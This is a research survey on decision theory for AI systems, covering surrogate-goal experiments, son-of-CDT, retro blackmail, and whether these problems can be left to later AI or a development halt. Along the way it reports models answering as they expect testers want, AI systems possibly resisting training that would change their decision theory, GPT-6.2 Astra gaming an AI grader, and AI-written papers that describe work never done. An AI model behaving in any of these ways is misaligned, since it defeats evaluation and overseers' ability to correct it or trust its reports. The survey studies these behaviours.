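Developers can also try to give a model a particular bargaining disposition. A surrogate goal works only if the agent responds to a threat against this added goal just as it would have responded to the original threat. Oesterheld and colleagues tested this in 101 scenarios with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2023 and 2024. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of money instead.

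The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** they explained the surrogate goal to the model and told it to adopt it.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model further on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three steps:** one prompt asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, a second translated it into the original kind of threat, and a third asked for a response to the translation.
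- **Three steps with a trained translator:** they also fine-tuned the model that did the translation.

In the three-step method, the model that makes the final decision never sees the surrogate threat, so it can't refuse on the grounds that burning money is harmless.

The researchers sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Fine-tuning came closest to matching that original rate, the three-step procedure came nearly as close, and plain prompting did much worse. However, they fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to translate so many threats that they had three-step results for only 55 of its scenarios.

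Small errors could matter. In the earlier example of Alice and Bob, if the agent gave in to the surrogate threat 3 percentage points less often, Alice would get $12 more on average by threatening the harmful ads.

A surrogate goal should also leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. The researchers tested this with 1,216 scenarios in which the model could prevent money from being burned but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method had the fewest side effects overall. It changed the model's choices by roughly 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Plain prompting changed them by a little over 5% if the model reasoned in writing first, and by more than 10% if it didn't. Plain prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some tests of general ability, apparently because the model refused more questions.

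The experiment shows that simple methods can produce the right responses in simple cases. But some models had seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial, so the researchers wrote prompts that led to more varied behaviour. Even strong models had often given in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend money on baking pineapple pizzas, and needed instructions not to. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real business could also respond to negative ads with its own. The experiment also didn't test credibility, because no threatener had to decide whether to believe that the agent had a surrogate goal.

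### What might carry over to later systems

A model may recognise a test question and give the answer it thinks the questioner wants. In the scandal example, Mythos 5 recognised the problem from Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT, recalled that they recommend refusing to pay, and wrote "The expected answer: No." Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have influenced its choice. In a real negotiation, a model would have no published answer to recall.

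Models' stated views may also differ from their choices. Some of Kimi K2.6's views and choices seem to match. Before the extra training, it never said in 20 tries that cooperating with a copy was irrational, and in the similarity study it always cooperated when the score was 100%. But in the training study, its rate of cooperation varied between prompts, even though each involved a copy. Its views after training also depended on the wording. It usually called cooperation with a copy irrational, but when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, it said no in all 20 tries.

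Later training could change any of these results. Kimi's views shifted after only 70 training steps, and the researchers suggest testing whether other training could prevent the shift or reverse it. The similarity study mostly used smaller, cheaper models, so larger ones may be better at recognising when a similarity score is meaningless.

These experiments also do not measure how much an agent can infer about another agent's choice from its own, which is what matters most for cooperation without contact. Even two copies of the same model can choose differently, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

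Besides being willing to cooperate, agents that never communicate may also need to predict each other's choices and settle on the same compromise. A model can favor functional decision theory (FDT) in every answer and still be unable to do either.

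## Whether the problems can be left to later reasoners

Present AI systems handle these problems unevenly, and later ones will probably do better. People could therefore leave the problems to the later systems and work on something else in the meantime.

### The case for waiting

Preventing AI systems from seizing control looks more urgent than avoiding a bad deal with a distant civilization, which seems a more remote concern. If people lose control, they also lose the power to act on anything they have learned about commitment or bargaining.

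A system able to take part in such dealings should also be able to study them. If it noticed that others could exploit its way of making decisions, it would have a reason to change it. In a 2018 discussion, one participant was more than 99% confident that a superintelligent agent with the right values that followed causal decision theory would turn out well for humanity. Such an agent could replace itself with a less exploitable successor before any dangerous rival appeared, or prevent one from ever appearing.

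Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that people might get away with using a CDT agent for a first, limited task. The agent would have to think only about matters close in space and time, fall short of superintelligence in most domains, and be unable to rewrite itself freely. But he thought people needed to understand decision theories that improve on CDT to know which restrictions to impose.

Clifton concedes in an agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk that the theory may also fit real systems badly, especially opaque ones produced by machine learning. For example, updateless decision theory does little to explain how a Go-playing program works. Some researchers expect that the first powerful systems will be only somewhat more capable than people and that ordinary safety methods will be enough for these systems. If so, people could use them to work out the theory before building anything stronger.

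Finally, some research might do harm, since an agent can weaken its own bargaining position by learning too much about a potential opponent.

### What the early research was for

Accounts differ on why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied decision theory. Wei Dai remembers a fear that an AI with a flawed theory would give in to distant threats, lose commitment races or fail to cooperate with other AIs. Rob Bensinger of MIRI says the main purpose was to find gaps in people's understanding of decision-making. He saw the strange advice that causal and evidential decision theory give as a sign that the gaps were deep. In his account, it would be fine for an AI to end up reasoning well by accident, as long as it was safe.

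Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, separate four arguments for this kind of research:

- **Incidental utility:** it helps with some safety problems, whether or not other research would help more.
- **Deconfusion:** people can't make advanced AI safe while they are confused about what agents are. Proponents compare this to attempting a moon landing without calculus.
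- **Precise specification:** a theory could be exact enough for people to build at least one safe agent from the ground up.
- **Prediction:** a theory could be exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do, including an opaque one.

The worry about poor fit most weakens the argument from prediction, which requires a theory that covers every system. It also weakens the case for precise specification if companies build powerful AI by other methods first. It matters less for deconfusion, because even an inexact theory can correct mistakes. For example, about 95% of the computer scientists whom Critch and colleagues asked were wrong about what two DupocBots would do.

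### Why a CDT agent keeps part of CDT

It is hard to rely on a capable system to repair its own decision theory, because it has to use its present theory to choose the next one.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that will soon face a copy of itself in a Prisoner's Dilemma where each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate. The copy will inherit the new code, so the rewrite causes both to cooperate, and the agent expects 2 instead of 1. After the copying, the same rewrite would change only the agent's own choice. The agent has the same goals and intelligence as before, but it now expects to gain 1 by defecting, whatever the copy does, so it leaves its code alone.

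Newcomb's problem shows what kind of successor such an agent would build. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent can rewrite itself at noon.

1. The agent treats the rewrite as an action and counts only what the rewrite causes.
2. If the predictor will examine the agent after noon, the new code causes the prediction. Code that takes one box earns $1,000,000 and code that takes both earns $1,000, so the agent prefers one-boxing code for this case.
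3. If the predictor examined the agent before noon, the rewrite can't affect the prediction. Code that takes both boxes earns $1,000 more, whatever the opaque box contains, so the agent prefers two-boxing code for this case.
4. The agent therefore writes code that takes one box if the examination came after noon and both boxes if it came before.
5. The new agent may later consider another rewrite. It still judges that one-boxing after an early examination would waste $1,000, so it keeps noon as the dividing line.

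Researchers call the resulting agent son-of-CDT. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, any agents that son-of-CDT creates will give the same importance to the moment when the original CDT agent wrote the code.

FDT agents leave Newcomb's problem richer than CDT agents, so a CDT agent that wants money has reason to build an FDT successor if the predictor examines the agent again after the rewrite. If the prediction depends only on the original code, the CDT agent expects an FDT successor to leave $1,000 behind and gain nothing by it.

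A rival that has the original code can exploit this. In Soares and Fallenstein's "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher has a copy of an AI agent's original code and can release a computer virus that would cost him and the agent $150 million each. The agent can stop the damage by paying $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. Before he decides, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse to pay.

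Let q be the probability that the researcher releases the virus. The agent treats q as independent of its choice, because his prediction comes from the original code. Its expected losses, in millions of dollars, are then

- without the patch: 100q
- with the patch: 150q.

The patch seems to cost 50q, so the agent doesn't install it. The researcher can work this out from the agent's original code, so he releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the agent had been the kind that installs the patch, he would have foreseen that and not released the virus. An agent certain that the virus was coming would even pay up to $50 million to avoid the patch.

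More intelligence need not change this. A brilliant CDT agent can see that agents that install the patch keep their money, but will still judge that installing it now would only make things worse.

There are ways out. The agent could hide its history, so that rivals don't know what its original code was. It might also suspect that it is a simulation that the researcher is running to make his prediction. Let s be the probability of this, and suppose that a simulated agent would care about the real agent's money. If the agent is the simulation, installing the patch saves the real agent at least $100 million. If it isn't, the patch costs at most $50 million. Under CDT, the agent therefore installs the patch whenever

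100s > 50(1 − s),

which means s is above 1/3. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines this way of reconciling CDT with the policy that looks best in advance. Like Neal's argument about Newcomb's problem, it doesn't help against a predictor that relies on proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the correct decision theory should endorse its own use, and they object to CDT because a CDT agent would want to replace its theory as soon as possible. But passing this test doesn't show that an agent has reached the right theory, because son-of-CDT also endorses its own use and is still open to exploitation.

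Researchers disagree about how much depends on the decision theory an agent starts with. Some think decision theories are more like values than factual beliefs, so very intelligent agents could keep different ones indefinitely. Others expect most real agents to end up with decision theories from one broad family, much as people with different priors usually come to agree after seeing enough evidence. However, evidence about what happened can't settle what an agent should suppose about choices it didn't make.

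Training may also become less able to correct an AI's decision theory. An AI that expects training to change its decision theory could resist for the same reason it might protect its goals, since the change would make it less effective by its present standards. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* recommends measuring the shift towards CDT in more realistic training, so that developers can shape these attitudes deliberately.

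### Concepts that outcomes cannot check

Anthony DiGiovanni has a more general argument against leaving everything to later systems. Some concepts help define what a catastrophic mistake is, but nobody can test views about them against results. These concepts include standards for choosing a prior, decision theories, and views about what one's own existence is evidence for.

DiGiovanni illustrates the problem with two copies of an AI that is excellent at everything for which feedback exists, and that are deciding whether to cooperate with superintelligences in other universes. One estimates the probability that certain distant minds make decisions as it does, and gets 0.213. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number. The first answers that those principles led to accurate forecasts in many other settings. The second asks why success in those settings is a reason to use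 the principles here, where nobody will ever see the result. They decide to consult an idealized version of their developers' views, but then have to decide what "idealized" means.

The same difficulty arises for an agent that is unsure which standards to use. Suppose one theory of reasonable belief leads it to cooperate with distant agents and another doesn't. To weigh the theories, the agent needs a probability that each is correct, but using either theory to set those probabilities would assume that theory is correct.

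A decision about distant cooperation may not be urgent, but the attitudes behind it could form early. The first AI systems that people hand these questions to will influence their successors. They could also influence people, because most people know little about decision theory and find it easier to consult a language model than a specialist. Even a loyal and highly capable AI could start from views that its developers would reject after more thought.

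DiGiovanni also gives more practical reasons to start now. An agent that is good at solving problems on its own may still do badly in commitment races, and it may take time to develop ways of making cooperative commitments credible. Knowing how often capable agents would clash by default would help people decide how carefully to deploy AI systems, even those with good intentions.

These arguments don't require anyone to settle decision theory first. DiGiovanni's minimal proposal is to instruct AI systems to be cautious about difficult decision-theoretic choices when they can't consult people, and to make sure the people they consult understand the issues. This would take little effort, and it would be worth doing even if later systems turned out to reason well, as long as caution didn't make them miss commitments they needed to make early.

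### Making AI good at philosophy

Wei Dai agrees that decision theory has too many open problems for people to choose a theory for AI systems with confidence. He would instead try to make AI philosophically competent and let it solve decision theory before making any very consequential decision that depends on the answer.

Leaving these problems to a later AI would draw on abilities that people lack and avoid committing anyone to a theory that may be wrong. But the AI could do philosophy badly. Dai worries more about subtler errors than about the AI settling on causal decision theory. For example, it might simulate another agent for too long, which would give that agent a reason to commit to an unfair demand.

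In 2012, Yudkowsky objected to asking an AI to compute answers to philosophical questions that its designers couldn't answer. In his view, such questions are hard because people don't know which procedure would produce the right answer, not because the calculation is too long. He compared the idea to a program that was supposed to solve the problem of free will after a thousand years of computing.

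The objection is weaker if an AI can improve its methods as it works, as human philosophers do. But someone still has to judge whether a change in method is an improvement, and DiGiovanni's list includes the standards for judging this. Dai's plan therefore requires people to recognize good philosophical reasoning, but not to know its conclusions in advance.

A related suggestion is that AI systems should avoid actions that make sense only under decision theories people might reject on reflection, and should help people think those theories through. This postpones the choice of a theory, and the AI does not have to make it alone.

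### Which parts of the research AI can do

AI can already do much of the mathematical work, because a proof checker can reject a wrong answer. Claude-based agents wrote most of the Lean code for Duclaux and colleagues. According to *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (Nautilus, 2026), ChatGPT had supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old problem about sets of numbers by early 2026. AI could work on several open questions in this area in the same way, such as how long a proof search two particular programs need before they cooperate. But a proof checker can't check whether researchers have defined the right thing.

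Conceptual questions have no set of correct answers to check a model's work against. In April 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with plenty of background material, though they helped with some tasks. It based this on its impression from using the models and had not measured it. The center is developing a benchmark to find out which research tasks it can hand over to models completely and where a person should check the work. It plans to keep the benchmark internal for now because training on it could improve models' general reasoning in ways that also carry risks.

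One way to measure progress without knowing the right answers is to grade arguments instead of conclusions. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) observes that both sides of a philosophical debate often agree on which arguments are important, even when they never agree on the answer.

Cooper and colleagues use this idea in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, published in August 2026. It has three parts:

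| What the test measures | Weight | Estimated best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expert ratings of arguments | 60% | 85 |
| Consistency of a model's stated beliefs and preferences | 20% | 100 |
| Skill at decision theory | 20% | 100 |

The first ceiling is below 100 because the human ratings are noisy, so the best possible overall score is about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 73.6. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would begin to reach the ceiling on rating arguments about a year later.

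This is better evidence than the impression from April, but the index covers many topics and doesn't test SPIs specifically. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and other researchers rated some of them independently. Their ratings agreed more closely with each other than with the models' ratings. But a high score means a model judges arguments as a few experts do, so it could share any mistake those experts have in common. The consistency test can catch a model that thinks "A and B" is more likely than A, but it doesn't remove this worry, because a consistent model could still start from bad principles.

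Finding flaws may be easier to automate than producing good theories. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a model that got better at rating critiques after further training on expert ratings, mostly by recognizing weak critiques, many of them written by models. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), models repeatedly proposed a definition of a concept, looked for counterexamples and repaired the definition. Over many rounds, the definitions became longer and less natural, and the models began to go in circles. Human philosophers tend to improve their definitions when they do this kind of work over long periods.

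A model can also exploit an AI grader. Zvi Mowshowitz's November 2026 review, *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but unwise, and very good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly. This is one reviewer's judgment, but the danger is real for research in which the grade is the only feedback.

Unsupervised AI research can go wrong even when records exist to check it. In November 2026, Inc. Russia reported on a Carnegie Mellon University experiment in which nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 open problems in physics, chemistry and related fields. None of the 135 papers met every requirement, and about 114 failed a check of research integrity, most often because they described work that the system hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers, including its own, and human scientists agreed with its ratings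 of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. A false report of an experiment can be checked against a log, but no similar record exists for catching a bad argument about which prior to use.

For now, it makes sense for AI to search for proofs, counterexamples and inconsistencies while people choose the definitions and judge the conclusions. This division of labour may not last long if AI scores on conceptual tests keep rising.

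### Theory during a halt

Suppose governments stopped companies from building more capable general agents but let people keep using existing ones. Work on proofs would lose little, because proof checkers and today's models would still be available. Arguments about what counts as a good decision could also continue, as they have since Nozick's 1969 essay.

Researchers could also keep running experiments on existing systems to test whether the choices of two copies vary together, or whether further training reverses a shift towards CDT. But they couldn't observe how more capable systems make commitments, whether rivals believe those commitments, or how closely such systems resemble each other. Results from existing systems might not carry over to more capable ones.

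The other loss would be help from stronger AI. Cooper and colleagues expect that once models can do this kind of work as well as human experts, what people produce with AI may far exceed what they produce without it. Critics of a halt can therefore argue that a few years of better AI would achieve more than decades of unaided theory. But Cooper and colleagues also want models to become useful for reducing risks early relative to when models acquire dangerous abilities, and suggest improving the relevant skills selectively. A halt that still allowed this would lose less of AI's help.

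Supporters of a halt can answer that having more time to develop the theory matters more than developing it quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares have called for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. If the comparison with a moon landing is right, researchers should work out the theory before anyone builds such a system. A halt would also delay when an early system's decision theory, or a hasty commitment by its developers, begins to shape what comes later.

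A halt could be useful even if the extra time didn't bring agreement. Researchers could identify commitments that would rule out SPIs, or work out which choices an AI should refer to people, without first deciding which theory is correct.

Another proposal is to halt later, once people have trustworthy AI agents of roughly human ability, and use those agents to work on the theory before anyone builds more capable ones. The hope of solving these problems with the first powerful systems depends on some such pause, because otherwise stronger systems could arrive before the theory is ready. Halting later would allow more help from AI than halting today. But people would have to recognize when to stop, and companies would have to stop just as their systems were becoming most useful.
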